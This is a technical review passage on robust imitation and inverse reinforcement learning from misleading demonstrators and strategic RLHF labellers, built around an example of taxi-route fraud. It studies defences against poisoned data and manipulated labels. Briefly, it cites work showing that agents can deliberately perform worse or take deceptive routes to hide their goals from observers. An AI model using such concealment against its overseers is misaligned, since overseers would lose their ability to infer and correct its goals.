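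Other methods settle the matter by assuming that poor behaviour is random (ILEED) or that most behaviour is good (RBIRL). Pan, Lu and colleagues instead ask an expert to check the labels on a few records. If most of the checked labels are wrong, they reverse every label and every expertise level. They used five queries in the main tests, but a single query gave similar results, with an average reward of 5,810 for the Ant robot in the harder test.

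In principle, this one answer can replace an honest majority. At the junction, LEOS-IL could cope with a fleet in which nine out of ten drivers cheat, as long as the expert correctly says that A is the better road. A wrong answer would reverse the ranking and make the worse road look better. If the sorting is accurate and the expert is right 90% of the time, a single query leaves a 10% chance of this reversal, and taking the majority of five answers leaves less than 1%.

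### Declaring a limit on each person's losses

The method of Kim and colleagues, introduced earlier, uses a declared bound ε on each demonstrator's losses instead of an estimated expertise level. For a reward function r and a demonstrator k,

loss(r, k) = (the most that any policy earns under r) − (what k's behaviour earns under r)

The feasible reward set contains every r for which loss(r, k) ≤ ε_k for each demonstrator k, where ε_k is that demonstrator's own bound. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any positive bound by shrinking all the rewards.

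An example with two drivers shows how the bounds combine. Suppose that only the time gap between A and B is unknown. An honest expert takes B on 1.8% of trips, with a declared bound of 0.1 minutes per trip. A novice takes B on 73% of trips, with a bound of 3 minutes.

| Demonstrators | Time gaps that fit the bounds |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | A is between 0.1 minutes slower and 5.6 minutes quicker |
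| Novice alone | A is between 11 minutes slower and 4.1 minutes quicker |
| Both | A is between 0.1 minutes slower and 4.1 minutes quicker |

The expert's choices rule out B being much quicker, because someone who nearly always takes A would then lose a lot of time. The novice's choices rule out A being more than 4.1 minutes quicker, because someone who usually takes B would then lose more than 3 minutes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) already showed that imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set in this way, but it assumed an optimal demonstrator was also present.

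Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the set of remaining reward functions comes to the truth when no demonstrator is optimal. They measure the gap as the largest loss the truly optimal policy could have under any reward function in the set.

According to the first theorem, the mismatch is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and the same weighted average of their bounds is small.

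The second theorem requires that at least one demonstrator rule out each badly wrong reward function, but no demonstrator has to be close to the best policy. A demonstrator can rule out a wrong function if their bound is close to their true loss and the function would increase the best policy's lead over them. Their loss under the wrong function is that increased lead plus the best policy's own loss, and the total exceeds the bound.

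Both theorems assume that the declared bounds don't rule out the true reward.

The method's advantage over fitting a softmax model is that adding more demonstrators doesn't by itself change the set. If a hundred more novices join the two drivers, all with the same habits and bounds, the range of possible gaps stays the same. An ordinary fit to the pooled trips would estimate that B is about a minute quicker. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy IRL can stay wrong by a constant amount in cases of this kind, even when the bound from their first theorem is arbitrarily small.

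The majority can still influence the result at the next step, though, when one reward function is chosen from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a policy known to be worse, such as random choice. With one expert and one novice, the average driver takes B on 37% of trips, less often than a random driver, so the rule picks the largest gap, 4.1 minutes in favour of A. With a hundred extra novices, the average driver takes B on 72% of trips, so the rule picks the other end of the range, where B is slightly quicker.

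### Tests with partial knowledge

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent between squares. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal and otherwise took the best ordinary route. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the final one knew them all. In that version, the loss fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL.

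In the second experiment, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder whenever the problem needed another. The model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% of the time when trained on all five. A model trained by maximum entropy IRL did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Part of the difference may arise because Kim and colleagues gave their own method an example of bad behaviour, an answer made up entirely of placeholders. Maximum entropy IRL had no such example, and the placeholder appeared in its training data mostly as something that demonstrators often wrote.

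All these demonstrators were ignorant of something, and none was hiding anything.

### Scoring a fraudster

An expertise level measures how often someone acts well, and a skilled cheat can have almost any level. The table shows how often different drivers take the better road at junctions like the one between A and B.

| Driver | Share of trips on the better road |
|---|---|
| Honest expert | 98% |
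| Novice who is wrong at every junction | 27% |
| Fraudster who cheats on every trip | 12% |
| Novice who is wrong at one junction in ten | 91% |
| Fraudster who cheats on one trip in ten | 90% |

The learner assigns a low skill level to the habitual cheat, much as it does to the beginner, so neither has much influence on the learned routes. This is good for passengers, but the learner wastes what the cheat knows about travel times and what the beginner's choices reveal about the goal. A driver who cheats only visitors from the airport gets a high skill level and keeps their influence.

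LEOS-IL also scores individual actions, so it might detect rare detours if generally poor drivers make them too. But if the better drivers do most of the cheating, the scores can be backwards. Suppose veterans' records across the city are 90% good and beginners' are 30% good, and airport trips are too few to change these levels. At the airport, veterans take a profitable long road on 60% of trips, while beginners, who follow the map, take it on 20%. If both groups make the same number of airport trips, veterans account for three-quarters of the trips on the long road, exactly their share of good records elsewhere. The learner scores the long road as certainly good and gives the short one a probability of only 0.25. The expert query doesn't fix this, because it can only reverse all the labels at once. This case is plausible, because the New York taxi drivers who most often drove between Midtown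 and LaGuardia were also the most likely to choose a longer and slower road.

The bounds of Kim and colleagues can handle a fraudster if they are accurate. The fraudster at the junction adds 3.5 minutes per trip, and any bound above that keeps the true gap in the set. But that figure is hard to find. A taxi company might base it on a driving test or years of service, and a fraudster would do well on both.

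Suppose the company declares a bound of 1 minute. The fraudulent driver takes B on 88% of trips, so the learner concludes that A is at most 1.1 minutes quicker, which rules out the true gap of 4 minutes. Adding the honest expert's trips narrows the range to between 0.1 minutes slower and 1.1 minutes quicker. The learner finds no contradiction that would reveal the error, because if both roads took equally long, no driver would lose any time and every bound would be satisfied. A generous bound avoids the error, but the learner can infer little from it. With a bound of 10 minutes, the fraudulent driver's trips would fit any gap from A being 11 minutes quicker to A being more than 80 minutes slower.

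Kim and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the bounds should start with mild ones and tighten them gradually while checking performance on separate data. This would expose the fraudster only if someone already knew the separate data were honest.

### Dropping people or giving them less weight

Discarding low-scoring demonstrations can fail to help, even when the demonstrators are honest. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 300 successful human demonstrations of the same nut-and-rod task on which Beliaev and colleagues had tested ILEED. The scores used measures such as length, smoothness and estimated effect on the trained robot, and only the best-scoring quarter, half or three-quarters were kept for training. Training on the shortest half gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. No selection did significantly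 better than the full set on this task or on an easier one, although the results are uncertain enough that gains of a few percentage points remain possible.

Choosing the shortest quarter of the demonstrations was almost the same as choosing by skill, since 60 of the 75 came from the more skilled operators and only three from the least skilled. Yet the robot succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. One likely reason is that slower operators get into awkward positions and recover from them, which a robot also needs to learn. The choice of score can still matter a lot. A quarter chosen for its variety contained 51 demonstrations from the least skilled operators, and success fell to 41.7%.

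Xu and colleagues' results suggest giving less weight to demonstrations from honest but clumsy people, as ILEED does, instead of removing them. The results don't show that a learner should keep a fraudster's detours, because the study included only demonstrations that completed the task. ILEED's results on the task suggest that weighting helps most when good data are scarce, since it gained 7 percentage points with the least skilled operators and nothing with the full set.

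A taxi company could also use low expertise levels to decide whose fixed-fare trips to check first for signs of fraud.

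## How can a learner guard against demonstrators who mislead on purpose?

A novice doesn't choose where to make mistakes, but someone who misleads on purpose can put errors where they are most profitable or most damaging, and can make them look ordinary. The fraudulent driver does this for money and may not know that a machine is learning from the trips. The rater who chose the worst answers meant to sabotage a chatbot's training, and researchers who study defences usually plan for this kind of adversary.

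False demonstrations mislead a learner more where it has little other evidence. Suppose someone adds ten false trips along the slow road B to the records of honest experts. At a junction with 1,000 honest trips, the estimated time gap falls from 4 minutes to about 3.6, but at a junction with only ten, it falls to about zero. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, make the same point about people who compare a machine's attempts at a task, where a false answer has the most influence when it concerns something that few earlier answers covered.

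The timing of false actions also affects how much harm they do. In *Divide and Repair*, Dasgupta (2023) altered 60% of the actions in 60% of a set of recorded games of Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. A program trained to copy unaltered games scores about 270. The median score fell to −17 when the false actions came towards the end of each game, and to −540 when they came at the start, because an early mistake puts the craft off course for the rest of the game.

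A search for strange actions would miss some kinds of tampering. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) shows that an attacker can damage a policy by tampering with its training data, without changing any of the demonstrator's recorded actions.

### Surviving any change to a minority of records

The most cautious defence assumes a limit on how many records are false but nothing about what they look like. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) let an adversary choose any share ε below one half of the records and replace them with anything. Each record consists of a situation and the action taken in it, and the untouched ones come from an expert.

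Their method estimates an average using the median of means, which splits the records at random into batches, takes the mean of each batch and reports the median of those means. Suppose 14 logs record a time of 10 minutes for route A, and someone has changed a fifteenth to 160. The ordinary mean is 20 minutes. If the logs are split into five batches of three, four batches have a mean of 10 and one has a mean of 60, so the median is still 10, and it would stay 10 however large the false time was.

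Behaviour cloning also relies on an average. It picks the policy π with the lowest average loss, where the loss on a record is −log π(a|s), so a single action that π considers very unlikely can count heavily. Liu, Tang and colleagues replace this average with a contest between π and a challenger π′:

minimise over π, maximise over π′: median over batches of (loss of π − loss of π′)

The challenger looks for the policy that beats π by the most in the median batch. If most batches contain only the expert's records, the expert's own policy is hard to beat there, so π has to move towards it. In practice, the program splits the records into new batches each round, finds the median batch and improves both policies on it.

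Each altered record can spoil only the batch it falls into. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore require batches of at most 1/(3ε) records, where ε is the fraction of records altered, so that at least two-thirds of the batches stay clean. If an adversary alters 90 of 900 records, for example, batches of three give 300 batches, and the adversary can spoil at most 90 of them.

No method that relies only on the records could tolerate an adversary who alters half of them. The adversary could make the altered half look exactly like the trips of honest experts in a city where B is 4 minutes quicker. The learner would see the same data if B really were quicker and the adversary had altered the other half. The theorem covers any altered share below half, but once ε exceeds one third, its stricter rule on batch size excludes even a batch of one record.

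With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies

average squared distance from the expert's policy ≤ constant × (log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

Here |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, N is the number of records, and δ sets the chance of failure. The distance runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The first term is the same as for cloning with clean data, and it shrinks as records accumulate. The second, τ, is the final value of the contest. Part of τ is proportional to the share of altered records, and more data will not remove that part.

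This still allows the concentrated fraud described earlier, in which a tenth of all trips were misleading and made up all the trips at five of the 50 junctions. A policy that is perfect at 45 junctions and completely wrong at five has an average squared distance of 0.1, about what the guarantee allows when ε is 0.1. The corresponding guarantee about reward is looser, because it multiplies the square root of the bracket by 1/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the bound on lost reward is about 32 times a constant, although the loss can't exceed 10 in a task where the reward is between 0 and 1 per step.

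The method did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. On four simulated walking robots, with up to 20% of 60,000 records altered, it nearly matched cloning on clean data. Ordinary cloning did far worse and did not recover when given more records. The method took two to four times as long to train as cloning on clean data. It also outperformed a method that repeatedly reweights records by how well they fit the latest policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues note that such reweighting can reinforce an early mistake. Robust Bayesian IRL carries the same risk because it also alternates between estimating reliability and reward. However, the experiments altered records at random and replaced their actions with random or extreme ones. An adversary who repeated one plausible error in a few chosen places would be a harder test.

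### The price of a guarantee

Ni and Lai give a guarantee for human feedback that shows more clearly what protection costs. In each of K rounds, the machine attempts a task and a person says whether the attempt was better than a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the honest answer and may reverse it, up to C times in all. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and κ is the least sensitivity of people's answers to differences in reward. The machine tries to do well in the worst share q of outcomes, where q = 1 means that all outcomes count equally. When the machine knows how its actions affect the world, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most about

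(d/κ) × √(K/q) + (d/κ) × C/q

leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

With d/κ as the unit and q set to 1, the first term is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and 20 reversed answers add only 20. If the adversary reverses a tenth of all answers, C is 1,000 and the second term adds 1,000, or 0.1 per round. More rounds don't reduce the per-round figure, because C grows as fast as K. If the machine counts only the worst fifth of outcomes, each reversed answer adds five times as much, while the first term, which reflects ordinary uncertainty, grows only by a factor of about 2.2.

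The method limits the influence of each answer before it arrives by giving a low weight to answers about attempts whose features earlier comparisons covered poorly. C reversed answers can therefore shift the estimate by at most a known amount, and the machine widens its range of plausible rewards by that amount. Honest answers about unfamiliar attempts also get a low weight, although they would have taught the machine the most.

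In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 reversed answers, the weighted method's average total loss was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that widened its range without weighting the answers lost between 5,367 and 5,505. A third version that ignored the adversary could lose less than either, because it considered a narrower range of rewards. But with 80 reversed answers, just over 1% of the total, its range excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials. The guarantee therefore makes the range trustworthy but sacrifices some performance, and it requires the learner to know an upper limit on C in advance.

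### Comparing with trusted demonstrations

A learner with some trusted demonstrations doesn't need to assume that most of the others are honest. Dasgupta uses a trusted set to decide which parts of a demonstration to keep, reasoning that adversaries often change only some parts and the rest may still be useful.

The method cuts each demonstration into two or three parts of equal length and compares each part with the matching part of the trusted demonstrations. One measure is how often both parts show the same action in the same state. The other is the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, both moving only forwards. A classifier uses the two measures to accept or reject the part. The method then learns a separate policy for each stage of the task from the trusted demonstrations and the accepted parts, and joins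 the policies.

In the Lunar Lander tests, altering 30% of the games hardly affected ordinary cloning. The table shows median scores when 60% of the games contained false actions.

| Position of false actions | Share of actions altered | First half | Second half | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 30% | kept | discarded | 144 | 277 |
| End | 60% | kept | discarded | −17 | 270 |
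| End | 90% | discarded | discarded | −100 | 269 |
| Start | 30% | discarded | discarded | −228 | 269 |
| Scattered | 30% | discarded | kept | 218 | 277 |
| Scattered | 60% | discarded | discarded | −49 | 269 |

The repair works in every test, but most of the benefit seems to come from the trusted set. In the 18 two-part tests with at least 60% of games altered, the classifier discarded both halves 12 times. The score was 268.76 each time, presumably because the program fell back on the trusted games alone. In the six tests where it kept a half, the score averaged about 270. Salvage helped more when Dasgupta cut the games into three parts. The score was then about 256 when everything was discarded, and 271 and 276 in the two heavily altered cases where one part was kept.

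A similar method can work even when most demonstrators are dishonest. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) train a classifier to tell trusted demonstrations from the rest. The program then learns its policy with each demonstration weighted by z/(1 − z), within fixed limits, where z is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the demonstration is a trusted one.

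Suppose that 60% of drivers at the junction are fraudsters who take B on 88% of trips, and the rest are honest experts. In an ordinary fit, B appears slightly quicker than A. If trusted drivers take B on only 1.8% of trips, an accurate classifier gives each trip along B a weight of about 0.03 and each trip along A the maximum of 2. With these weights, the estimated advantage of A is 3.9 minutes, close to the true 4. The trusted trips alone would have given the answer at this junction, so the method is useful only if what the classifier learns there also applies at junctions where the company has no trusted trips.

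Pandian and Baheri report that their method kept over 80% of its performance on simulated robots with up to 60% of demonstrations corrupted. Their theoretical guarantee is independent of the corrupted share only if the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − that share). A maximum of 2 meets this condition when at most half the demonstrations are corrupted, so beyond that point only the experiments support the results. Most of the corruption was random noise or shuffling, and in most cases the method kept more than half its performance even when every demonstration was corrupted. Since the trusted set was used only to weight the demonstrations, the corrupted ones must still have contained plenty of good behaviour. A fraudster's detours at an airport might not contain as much.

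### Learning what the fraudster wants

Both kinds of defence discard what a fraudster knows, but a learner that can work out the fraudster's reward can use the trips as evidence. The fraudulent driver at the junction gains a net 0.5 minutes' worth from each extra minute. This driver takes B on 88% of trips, which implies that B is better for the driver by 2 minutes' worth. The learner can divide 2 by 0.5 to infer, from dishonest trips alone, that B takes 4 minutes longer.

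He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to real fraud data from the payment company Ant International. The data covered about 1.29 million users and 26 million payments, grouped into 3.46 million sequences, each labeled by whether its last payment was fraudulent. They treated the fraudulent sequences as demonstrations. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and the action is the next payment. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine the last outcome with the next choice, so the same choice can earn a different reward after a success than after a refusal.

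The program starts with all weights at zero and simulates fraudsters who pursue the current reward. It raises the weight of any feature that is more common in real fraud than in the simulation, lowers the others, and repeats. He and his colleagues then added simulated frauds equal to 2.5% of the training data and retrained four detectors. As a control, they added the same number of copies of real frauds. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of frauds found among the 2% of payments that each detector rated riskiest.

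| Detector | Copies of real frauds | Simulated frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's own detector | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| GraphSAGE, which uses links between payments | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| TabFormer, which reads payments in sequence | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | +0.3 | −0.05 |

Repeating known frauds gave Ant's own detector about two-thirds of the gain, and two of the four detectors found slightly fewer frauds than with no additions. A 30-day test on part of the live traffic showed modest benefits. The share of fraud found rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

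The learned reward also pointed to repeated attempts after refusals, which appeared in 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones. This pattern raises the odds of fraud by a factor of about 16, but it would still not justify an accusation, because if one sequence in 100 were fraudulent, about 86% of the sequences with the pattern would belong to honest customers.

He and colleagues began with labels, so their study does not show that IRL can tell a fraudster from a confused customer. The labels cover only frauds that somebody recognised, so the learned reward may describe careless fraudsters better than careful ones. Applying a fraudster's reward to the wrong person also does serious harm. An honest expert who takes A on 98% of trips would appear to prefer it by 4 minutes' worth, and dividing by 0.5 would make the quick road look 8 minutes slower.

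### When the demonstrator hides the goal

A careful fraudster can also resist this kind of modelling. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) show that an agent can deliberately perform slightly worse than it could to mask its strategy from someone using IRL to infer it. Their main result is about hiding the limits the agent works under, but the same idea applies to its reward.

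People are no harder to mislead than algorithms. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, showed 69 people the partial routes of simulated agents and asked where each was heading. The participants knew that an agent might be hiding its destination, but they generally identified the destination less reliably when the agent was hiding it, as did an algorithm that expected honest behaviour. Concealment lengthened the agents' routes, in some cases to more than four times the direct distance. It also became less effective against the algorithm as the algorithm saw more of the route. A fraudster with a long record therefore has to keep giving up some profit to stay hidden, but a learner can't count on a short record to reveal the motive.

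### The cost of rejecting honest people

Suspicion also causes errors. The participants who expected deception misjudged honest agents too, tending to favour a wrong destination early in the agents' routes. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that these participants mistook a direct start towards one place for a trick.

The worst-case defences count any demonstration that doesn't come from an expert as corruption, including those from honest novices. In a fleet with 30% novices and 25% fraudsters, three-quarters of the drivers are honest, but only 45% supply expert trips. The guarantee of Liu, Tang and colleagues would cover the fraudsters alone, but not the fraudsters and novices together.

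Defenses against misleading demonstrations can also exclude experts who have found a better way. Suppose one driver discovers route D, which takes 8 minutes, and uses it on every trip. A method based on the median batch will ignore these trips because they are rare, and a comparison with trusted drivers will reject them because they are different.

Dasgupta anticipated this problem and added a second check that keeps a rejected part if it earned nearly as much reward as the trusted ones. In Lunar Lander, with 30% of games altered, the classifier alone would have discarded at least half of the usable material, partly because the spacecraft starts each game in a different place. Losing that material would have changed the final score by only 1 to 3%, since the trusted games were enough.

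The check requires the true reward, which is known in a game but which an IRL learner is still trying to infer. A taxi company can do part of the check with a GPS log, which will show that route D takes 8 minutes. A chatbot may have no such log. A specialist who rejects a popular but wrong answer and a saboteur who rejects a right one both disagree with the majority, and only someone who knows the subject can tell them apart.

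How strict the learner should be depends on which error would delay passengers more. If a tenth of the drivers at the junction are fraudsters, keeping their trips shrinks the estimated gap to 2.2 minutes, and the learner still sends passengers along A. Rejecting route D would add 2 minutes to every passenger's trip. If 60% are fraudsters, keeping their trips makes the learner send everyone along B, which adds 4 minutes to each trip. Being strict would then be worth losing route D, but with so many fraudsters the learner can only tell which drivers to reject by using trusted trips or some other outside check.

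## Can the reason to mislead be removed?

The defences described so far leave the fraudulent driver with the same reason to take route B. Another approach is to change how much a driver earns from the detour. As in the fixed-fare test, this should affect the fraudster but not the novice.

### Fares that don't reward detours

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?*, worked out such a change for Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Its passengers pay a base fare that covers the first few kilometres and minutes, then a charge for each further kilometre and minute. A driver who stretches the trip gains, per extra minute,

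(fare per km − running cost per km) × speed + fare per minute − earnings lost elsewhere

with speed in kilometres per minute. In Beijing between midnight and 6 a.m., the fare was 2.15 yuan per kilometre and 0.80 yuan per minute, running costs were 0.50 yuan per kilometre, and taxis averaged 0.629 kilometres per minute. An extra minute therefore brought in about 1.84 yuan before subtracting lost earnings. Between noon and 5 p.m., when rates were lower and traffic slower, it brought in about 0.83 yuan.

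During the day, drivers generally did better by finishing the trip and finding another passenger, but in the early hours passengers were scarce and a detour paid more. The share of trips with detours peaked between 2 and 5 a.m. in all four cities studied. In each city, a straight line relating the gain from a detour to the share of detours explained 76 to 81% of the variation over the day. Tian and colleagues extended the line to estimate the gain at which detours would disappear, which was 0.19 yuan per minute in Beijing. They then calculated fares that would lower the gain to that level at every hour. The base fare rises and the charge per kilometre falls, most of all in the early hours, while the average fare stays the same.

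They did not try these fares on real drivers. Night also differs from day in other ways, so the line may not predict what a new fare would do. New York's flat-fare airport trips are better evidence that the fare matters. The calculation also seems to understate the change needed. It includes the effect of the higher base fare on what a driver could earn elsewhere, but leaves out the effect of the lower charge per kilometre. If the average fare stays the same, average earnings do too, and the charge per kilometre has to fall further than calculated.

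Making detours unprofitable is not enough for a machine that learns from the trips. At the junction, A takes 10 minutes and B takes 14. So far, each extra minute has added money worth 1.5 minutes to the fare. The table shows what happens at lower rates.

| Added to the fare per extra minute | Fraudster's trips along B | Novice's trips along B | What the learner infers from the fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
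| 1.5 minutes' worth | 88% | 73% | B is 2 minutes quicker |
| 1 minute's worth | 50% | 73% | No difference |
| 0.5 minutes' worth | 12% | 73% | A is 2 minutes quicker |
| Nothing | 2% | 73% | A is 4 minutes quicker |

When the extra fare from the detour is worth 0.5 minutes, the driver loses money by taking it and most passengers get the quick route, but the learner still infers only half the true gap between the routes. The fraudster drives like an honest expert only when the detour adds nothing to the fare. A flat fare for the whole city would achieve this, but it would give drivers a reason to refuse long trips. A fare fixed in advance for each destination avoids both problems.

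Tian and colleagues also propose a warning system, which could help novices too. During a trip, a program adds the distance driven so far to the distance remaining on the recommended route and compares the total with the original plan. It does the same for time, warns the driver if the trip looks like a detour, and cancels the warning if the trip stops looking like one. A fraudster learns from the warning that somebody is watching, while a novice learns that the route is slow. Warnings were least accurate in the first half of the trip, when most detours seemed to happen. The study doesn't report whether they changed anyone's driving.

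### Averages and medians

Some people who rate a chatbot's answers care about how the chatbot turns out, and no payment scheme can change that. What they gain from a false rating depends on how the learner combines everyone's ratings.

Suppose five people want a setting to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively, and each prefers a result closer to their own value. If the learner uses the average of their reports, honest reports give 4. The last person can report 16 instead of 6, which raises the average to 6, the value they wanted. If the learner uses the median, the result stays at 4 whether that person reports 6, 16 or 1,000. Reporting a number below 4 would lower the median, moving it further from what they want.

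Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, restate a classical result that explains the difference. A rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, if the other people's reports determine which results a person can obtain and the rule picks the one that best suits that person's report. With the other reports at 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last person can obtain any median from 3 to 4, and an honest report of 6 yields 4, the closest available result to 6. Under averaging, they can obtain any result but must misreport to get the one they want.

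The median gives no such protection against a shared honest mistake. Suppose the people who want 2, 3 and 4 all misread the scale and report 7, 8 and 9. The five reports are now 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the median is 7. A rule that makes honesty the best policy doesn't help, because the three people think they are already reporting what they want.

### One labeller among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this problem to learning from comparisons. In its setup, k labellers who want different things each compare n pairs of answers. Each possible answer has d known features, and a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of them. An honest labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while a strategic labeller chooses as if they had different weights. The learner wants the policy with the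 highest average reward under everyone's true weights, but each labeller wants the policy that is best under their own.

Suppose one labeller values only accuracy and another only friendliness. Answer X scores ½ on both, and answer Y scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. A method that adds up the reported weights picks X, which is worth ½ to each labeller. If the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as the second likes it, the two friendliness weights cancel and the method picks Y, which is worth ¾ to the first labeller and 0 to the second.

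The damage can be much worse. Suppose ten of eleven labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. Answer X is accurate. Answer Y is inaccurate, scores 0.01 for mentioning the product, and is very long, though nobody cares about length. The eleventh labeller claims to care only about length, with a weight of 10. If Y's score for length is slightly higher than X's score for accuracy, Y wins. The eleventh labeller gains 0.01 from the lie, and the others lose 10 in total.

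Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a single labeller can make the policy learned by an existing method almost as bad as possible. The lie works because one person can claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined. It would fail if nobody could report a weight above 1. Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, can also be manipulated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. A labeller can therefore help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival, even in comparisons that the rival deserves to win.

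### The price of removing the incentive

A method can completely remove the incentive to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with more data.

The proof turns an election into a labelling problem. Each candidate becomes an action, and each voter becomes a labeller whose reward is 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof learning method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three candidates can win and the result doesn't depend on chance, the only such rule is dictatorship, under which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

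Suppose there are ten labellers. The dictator ranks X first and Y second, and the other nine rank Y first and X last. The method picks X, which gives a total reward of about 1, although Y would have given almost 10. A rule under which only two candidates can ever win avoids dictatorship, but does badly when everybody dislikes both of them.

Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. If the ten labellers have ten different favourites but share a second choice, the lottery satisfies one of them and leaves the others with almost nothing. The shared second choice would again have given almost 10.

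### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Because of the margins, this gives a range of possible medians.
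4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

In the example with eleven labellers, the median weight on length is 0 and the median weight on accuracy is 1, so the false claim has no effect.

The guarantee holds only if the learner can set each feature independently. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lowers every feature with a negative one. A labeller who likes a feature can't raise it further by exaggerating, because only the sign of the median matters, and claiming to dislike it can only lower it. Without independence, lying about one feature can affect another, as when the first labeller pretended to dislike friendliness to get more accuracy. Chatbot answers probably often lack this independence, because a thorough answer is hard to keep short.

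If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a labeller's best choice. With a limited number of comparisons, an estimated weight can come out with the wrong sign, and a labeller might gain by guarding against that. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons per labeller roughly halve this limit. If everyone is honest, the learned policy falls short of the best average reward by at most

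constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × c × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where c measures coverage of the best policy alone. The first term shrinks as labellers join, but the second grows. Doubling the number of labellers requires about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term level, or eight times as many in total.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as labellers join. This happens when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but may not happen otherwise. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6, so the learner should raise the feature. But the median is −1, so the method lowers it, however many people take part.

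Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to combine preferences that people have already reported, rather than how to estimate preferences from noisy answers. They show that holding a separate vote on each question the machine will face is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because each question has only two possible answers, and exaggerating a preference gains nothing because a vote doesn't record its strength. For the same reason, three people with a slight preference will outvote two with a strong one.

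### Paying for honest answers

A learner can also charge people for their influence. Rawat describes research that applies the VCG mechanism, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, to the training of language models. Each person pays for the loss their report causes others. In the example with two labellers, the first gained ¼ by pretending to dislike friendliness, while the second lost ½. Charging the first labeller ½ makes the lie unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid such payments because, in their view, these are often impractical.

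All this assumes that labellers are like voters, with a legitimate say in the result. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role authority and distinguishes it from two others: extending the designers' own preferences to new cases, and supplying evidence. Someone judging whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug is closer to supplying evidence. The main problem may then be that the labeller has no reason to check the dose carefully.

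When the employer doesn't know the right answer either, it can pay two labellers if their answers match. This discourages careless guessing but rewards shared mistakes. If 80% of labellers believe the same wrong dose is correct, a pharmacist who gives the right one matches a random colleague only 20% of the time, and would earn more by repeating the error.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, instead give labellers some questions twice and compare each labeller's two answers. In their model, a labeller pays attention to some questions and answers the rest at random. If attentive labellers contradict themselves 5% of the time, a labeller who always pays attention will give the same answer twice on 95% of repeated questions, and one who pays attention to 80% of questions will do so on 86%. Checking labellers against an expert took at least 100 to 500 questions per labeller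 on three of the four datasets examined, because many of the choices were close.

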